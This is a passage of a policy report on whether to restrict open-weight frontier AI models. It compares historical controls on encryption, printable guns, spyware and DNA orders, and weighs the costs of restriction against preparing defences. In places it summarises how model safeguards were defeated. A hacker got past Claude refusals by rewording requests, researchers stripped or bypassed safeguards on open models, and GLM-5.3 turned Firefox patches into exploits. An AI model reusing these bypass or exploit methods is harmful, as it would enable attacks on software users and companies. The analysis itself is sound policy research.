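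If a developer in a third country published an equivalent model, X and Y would suffer the harm regardless, and each would do better by publishing too. An agreement would therefore have to include every state able to produce such a model. Few states can today, but more will be able to as training gets cheaper.

### What governments have agreed

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that in September they set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI. None of this limits the publication of weights. The channel could still be useful for open models, for instance by letting one government warn the other that someone had stolen a dangerous model.

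Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Beijing does not seem to take that phrase literally. If it did, it would have to rule out publishing a dangerous model, because nobody controls the copies. In October the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson used almost the same words to justify the draft controls, then encouraged open-source release. The spokesperson also promised to make technology exports easier among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

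In a statement on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 would be a sensible place to discuss open weights because nearly all the leading publishers are based in its members, which include the United States, China, France and the European Union. So far, the proposal sets no limit on what those publishers may release. Independent checks would matter for open-weight models only if they took place before release.

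### Checking that states comply

Publication is unusually easy to verify. A developer that wants people to use its model has to announce it, and any government can then download the file and test it without sending inspectors into a laboratory or a military base.

This evidence arrives too late to prevent the harm. States that wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to test the model beforehand, perhaps through an interface so that the developer could keep the weights. The British and American institutes' early tests of Kimi K3 came close to this. China's registration system could also give Beijing advance notice, which it could share with other governments.

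Leaks are harder to judge. If a Chinese or American model appeared on a torrent site, investigators could probably identify it by comparing its answers with those of the developer's own service, but they might never learn whether a thief took it, an employee was careless or a government released it on purpose. An agreement could avoid this problem by holding each state responsible for any weights that leak from its companies, whatever the cause. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese officials considered a domestic version at their July meetings with developers, where they raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

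Nobody can verify with much confidence that no one is training models in secret. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the rate assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100s working for 100 days. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, but a satellite image can't show whether it is training a weapons model or running a shopping app. Smaller runs, including the fine-tuning that turns a permitted model into a dangerous one, would be even harder to detect.

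An agreement on publication could work without solving that problem, because a model trained in secret adds nothing to the public level until someone releases or steals it. The table also suggests that a state would not need perfect verification. At h = 20, if X restricts and Y cheats, X scores −20, only 3 points worse than if both had published. X could recover some of those points by publishing its own model the next day. X might not, however, find out about a secret military model until Y used it.

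## What controls on other copyable technologies achieved

Governments have tried before to limit the spread of copyable technologies, and some of those attempts are old enough to judge. American controls on encryption software are the most complete case, because they collapsed within about ten years of their first serious challenge.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. People shared it through internet discussion groups, and it was soon being used abroad.

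Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

The controls had more effect on companies. For much of the 1990s, an American company could easily export a web browser only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one by trying keys on about 120 computers for eight days. The version sold in the United States used 128-bit keys, which would take 2^88 times as much work to break this way. Many Americans used the weak version too, because downloading the strong one meant proving where they lived.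 So for several years the law weakened the encryption that most people used, although anyone determined could get PGP for free.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge ruled in his favor on the grounds that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did.

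Under the new rules, issued in January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products after a single government review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government. The court case was one reason for the change. Another was that American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. A 1999 survey by George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Ten years after PGP's release, little remained of the export controls beyond reviews, notices and a ban on sales to a few embargoed countries.

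Export controls on encryption also left a security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the old export-grade encryption, which programmers had never removed from the software.

### Files for printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printing a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. Wilson complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies.

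Defense Distributed sued in 2015 but failed to win a preliminary injunction. In 2018 the Trump administration settled by agreeing to let it publish, but a group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. Wilson started selling the files to American customers instead.

In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, which normally exclude published information. Commerce made an exception for gun files, requiring a licence to post one online if it is ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. More litigation delayed this part of the change until 2021. The licence requirement is the closest American precedent for keeping export controls on model weights that a developer wants to publish, since it applies to a file even when its owner means to give it to everyone.

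The rule gives a company like Defense Distributed a reason to check who its customers are, but it has not made the files scarce. Also in 2020, designers in Europe released plans for a semi-automatic carbine that needs no factory-made gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have since used it in combat. Ten years after the Liberator, printable guns were much better, even though the law on publishing the files was stricter than in 2013.

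Regulators have had more success with physical parts. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits of unfinished gun parts as firearms, so their sellers must add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds.

### Intrusion software

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods that need export licences. In December 2013 they added to the list tools for intrusion software, which breaks into a phone or computer without the owner's knowledge. Reporters and researchers had found that European companies such as Hacking Team in Italy and Gamma, the maker of FinFisher, were selling these tools to governments that used them against dissidents.

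The members tried to spare ordinary security work by controlling the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software rather than the software itself. But they also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, which a researcher may have to share when explaining a newly found flaw to a software company. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew as a sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it could not be sure that bringing the results home would be legal.

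Commerce shelved its proposal and asked for changes to the agreement. In December 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. China's ministries face the same difficulty with their draft controls, which would prohibit exports of AI that generates malicious code but allow licensed exports of AI that finds vulnerabilities.

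Intrusion software spread mainly through sales, many of them approved by governments. Italy let Hacking Team export widely until 2016. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, licensed exports by the spyware company NSO Group. Some tools also spread through theft. In July 2015 someone published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, which revealed unreported flaws in Adobe Flash, and criminals were using those flaws within days.

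Ten years after the agreement, the control was still in force, but the spyware trade was thriving. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or phone-searching tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Licensing did let German prosecutors charge four former managers of the FinFisher companies in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, but the business had already closed.

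### Orders for synthetic DNA

The genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, so anyone can copy them. Turning a sequence into DNA takes chemicals and a synthesis machine, so most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can check each order before shipping it.

Several of the largest DNA synthesis companies agreed on a common screening procedure in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Members of the industry's screening group have put their share of world capacity at about 80%. By that estimate, a voluntary control still covered most of the market ten years after the guidance, which none of the three controls on software or files matched.

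That figure greatly overstates how well the screening works. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers used simple methods to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The remaining fifth of the market matters too, because an attacker will look for a careless supplier instead of choosing one at random.

Still, screening can offer several chances to stop an attacker, whereas publishing a model's weights is a single decision. If an attacker needs ten separate orders and screening misses a dangerous order half the time, the chance of all ten getting through is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, provided the misses are independent. The MIT result suggests they are not, since one good disguise can fool nearly every supplier. But suppliers can also repair their screening for all future orders, while a developer can't repair the copies of an open-weight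 model that other people hold. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise them. The software's makers then issued updates that caught most of the redesigned versions.

The Biden administration planned to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Benchtop machines that print DNA could eventually make screening less effective, because their owners don't need to order DNA from a supplier.

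### The British law on abusive-image models

The closest precedent for restricting open-weight models is a new British offence aimed at models made to produce images of child sexual abuse. Britain had already outlawed such images, including AI-generated ones, but not the models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs, electronic files and online services, so it clearly includes model weights.

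The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) how offenders make models that generate such images. They train a small add-on file that changes the output of a general open image model. Training an add-on to depict a particular child can take as few as 20 to 30 pictures and 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. The file is easy to share and works offline. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, some trained to depict known victims of abuse.

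The offence depends on what someone made or adapted a model to do. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. A company that publishes a general image model therefore probably commits no offence, even if offenders later adapt the model. Hosting providers are not liable if they did not know what a user had uploaded and remove it promptly once they do. British companies can be liable for what they do abroad.

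Testers could break the law by holding an abusive model, or by producing an illegal image to find out whether a model can make one. The Act will also let ministers authorise organisations to possess such models for testing.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police. The offence was not one of them. Under the Act, it starts only on a day that a minister appoints, and in late August the official text still marked it as not in force, along with the matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. In October, Pandey (2026) wrote in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that adapting a model for this purpose was already illegal, but the article gives no starting date and may mean only that Parliament had passed the law.

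So there are no results to judge yet, only figures from before the law could have had much effect. Pandey reports that the IWF confirmed 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, or 2.8 times the previous year's monthly rate. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF suggests that the spread of open video models may have contributed, but warns that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. For the same reason, a fall in those totals after the offence begins would be weak evidence of success. Prosecutions and the number of these models still on offer where analysts already monitor would be a better guide.

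Other countries are further behind. In March 2026 no American federal law explicitly banned such models, according to the IWF, and the European Union was still negotiating a ban.

### Removal by hosting sites

Hosting sites can act without a new law. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, recommends that these sites remove models that were trained on abuse images or can produce them.

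Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model from 2022, was an obvious candidate for removal because Stanford researchers found in 2023 that its training data included images of child abuse. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, its writers asked Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, why they still hosted the model. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its widely used copy from Hugging Face, but other users uploaded replacements. That November, a Partnership on AI (2024) case study still described models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular means of making child abuse images in dark-web communities.

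Civitai later banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Some produced sexual images of teenage celebrities, which broke Hugging Face's rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that most of this material seemed to come from an effort to archive Civitai and was not hard to find.

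These removals therefore moved many models from one large site to another. Removals might achieve more if all the large sites checked uploads against a shared list of banned files, though a slight change to a file would defeat a simple check. Nobody has published a good measure of how many casual users give up when a model disappears from the site they know.

The IWF's observations give some evidence that monitoring deters people. Offenders on the forums it studied advise one another against using cloud models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might identify them, and some forums ban members who try. The offenders choose open models that they can run privately.

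### Comparing the cases

Four features help explain why some of these controls lasted longer than others:

| Technology | Cost of copying | Scarce inputs | Capable suppliers | Detecting use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | None | Thousands of programmers in many countries | Easy to see, but nearly all of it is innocent |
| Printed-gun files | Almost nothing | Ammunition, and a printer | Many hobbyists | Hard until someone finds or fires the gun |
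| Intrusion software | Almost nothing once it leaks | Unreported flaws, which software makers keep repairing | Dozens of companies, plus state agencies | Hard, though specialists can find traces |
| Synthetic DNA | Nothing for the sequence, more for the molecule | Synthesis machines and laboratory skill | Dozens of companies | Easy when the customer orders, hard later |
| Abusive-image models | Almost nothing | A general image model to adapt | Anyone with a decent computer | Hard until the images circulate |
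| Open-weight frontier models | A few hours of downloading | Thousands of advanced chips to train, far fewer to run | Probably fewer than 20 companies | Hard on private machines, easier on rented ones |

Frontier models differ most from encryption and gun files in how few suppliers they have. Zimmermann wrote PGP alone, and thousands of other programmers could have written something similar, so stopping him would have changed little. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, because training requires so many advanced chips. A government that persuades or compels those companies to withhold a model can keep it from the public for some time, which was never possible with encryption.

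After publication, the small number of suppliers no longer matters. Kimi K3's files are 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. That is much slower than downloading PGP, but it would not delay a criminal group for long. K3 still needs expensive hardware to run, so for a while it resembles synthetic DNA more than a gun file, and hosting companies have the role of the DNA suppliers. Smaller models can run without such hardware.

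Abusive-image models complicate control because adapting a model takes far fewer resources than building one. A small number of developers with a large computing budget built Stable Diffusion, but thousands of people could then make specialised versions. Counting only the companies that can train a frontier model would miss everyone who can fine-tune one for a harmful purpose. A law against harmful adaptations, like Britain's, has to deal with all of those people rather than the one company covered by a rule on the original release.

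Suppliers' attitudes, which the table omits, also matter. DNA companies screen voluntarily because a link to an attack could ruin them, and screening loses them few sales. Zimmermann and Wilson wanted to spread their files and thought the restrictions were wrong. Open-weight developers are somewhere in between. They want people to copy their models, but Z.ai was willing to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, and most have customers and investors to lose.

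### How far the comparison goes

A sceptic could object that these analogies prove little because the harms are so different. Strong encryption protected far more people than it endangered, and online banking and shopping now depend on it. Americans who want a gun can usually buy one, so 3D-printed guns add little to the danger there. The collapse of those controls did no great damage, but that is no reason to expect the same if controls fail on a model that helps someone start a pandemic. A control that eventually fails may also have been worth imposing, since a two-year delay is worth far more when it holds back a deadly virus than when it holds back private email.

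These controls also differ in their side effects. Export controls on encryption made ordinary products less secure, while DNA screening causes honest customers little more than paperwork and an occasional delay. The side effects of a ban on publishing a frontier model could be much closer to either one, depending on the model and on what else people can download.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Encryption and 3D-printed guns are famous partly because the controls on them failed publicly. Including secrets that governments have kept, such as details of nuclear weapon design, would give a more encouraging picture. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of one feature from another.

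The objection is right that these histories cannot settle whether to restrict open models, because that depends on how much harm and how much good a model would do. But some conclusions about copying and enforcement apply to model files as well as gun files. Officials took about two days to act against the Liberator and two years to open a case over PGP, both too late. A faster agency would not have helped much, since people had copied the files within hours. Any control meant to prevent a model's spread has to work before its weights are public.

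Weak controls can still change what most people use. The 40-bit limit did not keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it, but for years millions of people used weak encryption because it came with their browser. Rules for large hosting sites would probably change which AI models most people use but have little effect on the offenders the IWF describes, who already keep their models offline.

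The Wassenaar members' trouble with definitions is also likely to recur, because it arose from hacking tools having both legitimate and harmful uses. Britain avoided the problem by defining its offence by purpose. That works for abusive-image models because nobody except a few authorised testers has an honest reason to make one. It would not work for a general model that finds software flaws, since its developer can truthfully say the model was made for programmers. Lawmakers would have to restrict such a model based on what it can do, and the restriction would again cover honest security researchers unless the law exempted them from the start.

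## The costs of restriction and the case for preparing defences

Like the old controls on encryption, limits on open-weight models would have costs, mostly for people with no interest in causing harm.

### What people use open weights for

A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company can run a downloaded model on its own computers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a local model keeps working when the connection fails and answers without the delay of contacting a data centre, which matters for a car or a rescue drone. But the models that run in cars are small, so a rule aimed only at the most capable models would hardly affect them.

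Open weights are also cheap to use, because any company with servers can offer the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) explains that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer of a closed model faces no such competition to host it.

Some research is impossible without the weights. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed them to strip the safeguards from 21 models. The first *International AI Safety Report* points out that developers from minority-language groups can fine-tune an open model on their own texts. It also notes that flaws found in open models can expose flaws in closed ones, which helps attackers as well as researchers.

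The June 2026 directive against Anthropic is the best evidence for the value of running models independently. Customers around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a letter from a government that most of them can't vote for. A company running Kimi K2.7 on its own machines would have kept its access.

Poorer countries depend on other people's computers even more. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States and China together have 49 cloud regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world has 52. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power. A country without AI chips can still download a small model and adapt it on ordinary servers, but it can't run Kimi K3, which needs about 24 accelerators. The poorest countries would therefore lose little at first if the largest models stayed closed, but they would lose more later because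 developers distil many small models from large ones.

Nobody has measured the value of open models well. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, but many are slight variations that few people use. Download counts can also mislead, because one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times. A better measure would be what users would have to pay or give up if they switched to a closed model.

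### What each kind of rule would take away

The losses depend on the rule and on the user. These are the likely effects if a rule covered only the most capable models and other countries' developers followed it too:

| User | Ban on publication | Testing rule | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with private records | Keeps its old model and never gets a stronger one | Gets the models that pass, somewhat later | Stays six months behind |
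| Start-up that publishes models | Loses its main way of attracting users | Pays for tests and waits for a verdict | Competes with newer closed models |
| Outside safety researcher | Has to rely on a developer's permission | Can't freely study the models that fail | Studies each model late |
| Country with few chips | Loses later small models distilled from large ones | Loses little if most models pass | Loses little |

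A six-month delay on every open release would leave users permanently six months behind where they would otherwise be. According to Mozilla's fit to METR's data, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If open models improved at the same pace, the delay would limit users to models that could handle tasks only 47% as long (1/2^(6/5.5)). Most users could rent a closed model in the meantime, so the full loss in capability would fall on those who can't, such as the hospital.

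A testing rule does the least harm if few models fail the test. But a model that fails because it is good at finding software flaws is also the model a security team most wants.

### Whether restriction drives use underground

Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will keep using AI without supervision. Some will turn to unofficial copies, others will depend more on foreign clouds, and others will move to providers outside Western rules. Gomes cites a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

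Neither example involves a limit on model weights. People could smuggle chips and use chatbots in secret because both already existed. If a developer never publishes a model and nobody steals it, people have no copy to use in secret and can only switch to a substitute from elsewhere. The argument therefore works well against banning a model already in circulation, such as Kimi K3, but is much weaker against withholding a new model that has no open equivalent. The closest evidence about weights is Civitai's ban on models of real people, after which users uploaded thousands of the files to Hugging Face.

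The effect of a ban also depends on which users move to private copies. Suppose 1,000 businesses use an open model through hosts that watch for attacks, and a ban leads 300 of them to run private copies. The authorities can no longer monitor those 300, but if none of them was planning an attack, the risk of misuse hasn't grown. Criminals who worry about monitoring probably had private copies already. The harm is that nobody can warn the 300 businesses when someone finds a hidden flaw in the model.

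Gomes describes two better policies. One restricts weights but gives people monitored cloud access at subsidised prices, which should keep many honest users where auditors can see them. The other, which Gomes prefers, allows open release and builds checks into chips, so that a chip can prove what it is running and limit large jobs that lack approval. This system would take years to have much effect because chips already sold will keep working. It would also have to include Chinese chips, and governments could abuse it to watch lawful users.

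### Whether restriction hands the field to China

Brookings warns that American rules penalising open models would cede global leadership in them to other countries. In one sense that has already happened, because most of the leading American companies chose to keep their best models closed, even though American law has not stopped anyone from publishing weights.

An American ban would still weaken American influence further, since it would end attempts to catch up with Chinese open models. The best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in early December, so users abroad would lose a choice of supplier more than capability. That choice has some value. The Manhattan Institute cites government tests that found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. It also reports that several Chinese models write less secure code depending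 on who the user is.

The choice would become more valuable if Beijing stopped granting licences for open release automatically and began deciding each application. If American publication were banned as well, the world would depend on a few companies in Europe and elsewhere for strong open models.

Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese makers took over markets abroad. The comparison fits foreign markets well, because an American ban can't stop a company in Brazil from adopting a Chinese model such as Qwen. But it doesn't fit a testing rule that treats American and Chinese models alike, because that rule would put American developers at a disadvantage mainly in markets where Chinese developers didn't have to pass the same tests.

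### Power in a few hands

If only closed developers have the strongest models, those developers decide who may use them. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and later added about 150 more, while everyone else had to wait. Governments can then control access through the companies, as the Commerce Department did in June. Officials may have had good reasons, but a bank that lost access to Mythos 5 had no say in the decision.

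Published weights protect against this, since nobody can withdraw a copy. They do less to prevent concentration in the long run, because few companies can pay to train the next model, and those companies can stop publishing, as Meta did for several months this year. A government that restricts open weights could also limit the power that the restriction creates, for example by having an independent body decide who gets vetted access, with published criteria and a right of appeal.

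### Adaptation buffers

The other approach is to assume that dangerous abilities will spread and try to make them less harmful before they do. The best-known statement of this approach is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board.

Toner separates two policy aims. Governments can track how close anyone is to the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with the largest computers. Keeping a particular ability from terrorists, such as help with engineering smallpox, is much harder because the cost of achieving any given ability keeps falling.

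A control would have to cover more and more people as the cost fell. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

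Toner's alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that a dangerous ability is coming and its becoming widely available. In symbols,

buffer = F + L

where F is how long before the first closed model experts can clearly foresee the ability, and L is the lag before an open model matches it. With a lag of five months and no warning, defenders have five months. With a year's warning, they have 17. Better forecasts could therefore add more time than any delay a single country could impose.

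Toner supports short delays too, to lengthen L, and objects only to making permanent denial the main strategy. She admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. She also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control, since societies have no experience of adapting to that.

A buffer helps only if people use it to prepare defences. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Toner recommends screening synthetic DNA as one defence, yet that May the US government sent the planned screening rules back for revision.

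Researchers who study how societies adapt to AI look for defences at every stage of an attack. For a cyberattack on a power company, these could include checking who rents large amounts of computing, separating the office network from the grid's controls, and keeping spare equipment to restore electricity within hours. Only the first depends on which model the attacker used. The other two also help against human hackers, and spare equipment helps after storms too.

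Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience is a better policy than nonproliferation. They think limiting access to models is hard to enforce and leaves society brittle, because a single leak undoes the protection. They add that requests to a model often don't reveal whether the use is good or bad, since a request for help with a marketing email may look the same as one for a fraudulent email.

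*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young and rather careless hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. The hacker told the models that the work was authorised. Together they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past those refusals by rewording the requests more politely. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

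The case shows that closed models can also fail, but it doesn't show that denying access is pointless. The companies could have banned the hacker's accounts if they had noticed the misuse, and they can improve their checks. Relying on resilience also means that people will be harmed by attacks that succeed while defenders are still adapting. An attack on a power company may cause a week of disruption, but a pandemic could kill millions of people.

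### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

The restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders time to prepare. Anthropic (2026) announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it first gave access to companies such as Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, and to the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 10,000 they have fixed.

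Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, where progress is public. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| Open-source flaws, all levels of severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
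| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the software's maintainers patched about 3. That left 4,458 unpatched. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if no new reports arrived.

The backlog is smaller than it looks. About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' own request, and some were false alarms. Maintainers may also have fixed flaws without telling anyone. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of the programming tool curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six as minor. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, rather than 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the lower figure includes only the flaws that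 Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the higher one includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 listed flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. That could mean the flaws weren't useful to attackers, or that defenders fixed them first.

Patching software flaws is now slower than finding them. In the open-source projects, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week in the open-source projects.

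Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, though they cannot query the model directly, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits pay for more scanning and draft patches, but a maintainer still has to check each patch.

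### A deadline of four to seven months

AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking. Counted from 7 April, that gave defenders until some time between 7 August and 7 November. In late August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. One of them published such a model in less than three months. Defenders should therefore plan for the short end of any estimate.

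Four months is barely enough time for the software industry's usual process of disclosing flaws. By convention, a person who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, but if the maintainer releases a patch within that period, the person waits until about 45 days after the patch. A patch released on day 89 would delay publication until around day 134, 4.4 months after the discovery. A flaw that defenders find on the first day of the four months could therefore still be secret when an equally capable open model becomes available.

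A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 access to patches that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model used about $1,000 of computing to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, reports that the attack worked on all six versions of Firefox current between 17 September and 26 October. The model needed 12 to 48 hours each time. It failed against Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

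Defenders have days rather than months to respond to this kind of attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, that keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it used to and that projects need to release fixes faster. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on 27 October, after the researchers reported it.

October also brought a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, which people in the industry called "Black October". It led Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, to revisit his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a costly overhaul of how the industry handles software. So far the disruption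 has mostly hit companies that run large online services, while public infrastructure has kept working. Nobody has shown how much of it came from open models.

### Defences that take longer

Other defences need far more time than software patches:

| Defence | Time it has taken | Is a lag of 4 to 7 months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and updating a browser or a cloud service | Days to weeks | Yes, if the company starts at once |
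| Patching open-source software | Two weeks for a serious flaw, but with a large backlog | For the worst flaws only |
| Updating hospital equipment and factory controls | Often years | No |
| Replacing a form of encryption | About ten years | No |
| Developing and distributing a vaccine | One to two years at best | No |

Encryption is slow to replace because it is built into so many products that have to work together. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method that helped prove a website was genuine, but the main browsers did not stop accepting it for that purpose until 2017. In 2016, the United States began looking for encryption that can resist quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024. In 2022, the government set a target of completing the switch by 2035.

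Covid vaccines were developed exceptionally fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine that December, helped by years of earlier research on related viruses. But only about half the world's people had received a full course by the end of 2021.

A few months' extra delay is worth most when a defence is nearly ready. Suppose a hospital group needs six months to update its machines and the lag is five months. It is exposed for one month, and two more months of delay would remove that exposure. If a vaccine takes 24 months, the same delay shortens the exposure from 19 months to 17.

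Governments can start building biological defences, which take a long time to put in place, before a dangerous model exists. They can stockpile masks, monitor sewage for new viruses, screen DNA orders and keep vaccine factories ready, all without knowing which virus will come. Until these defences are in place, the case for withholding a model that could help start a pandemic is much stronger than the case for withholding one that is good at hacking.

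### Helping safer open models along

Governments could also encourage safe open releases. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats and the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, they should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passes an independent risk test.

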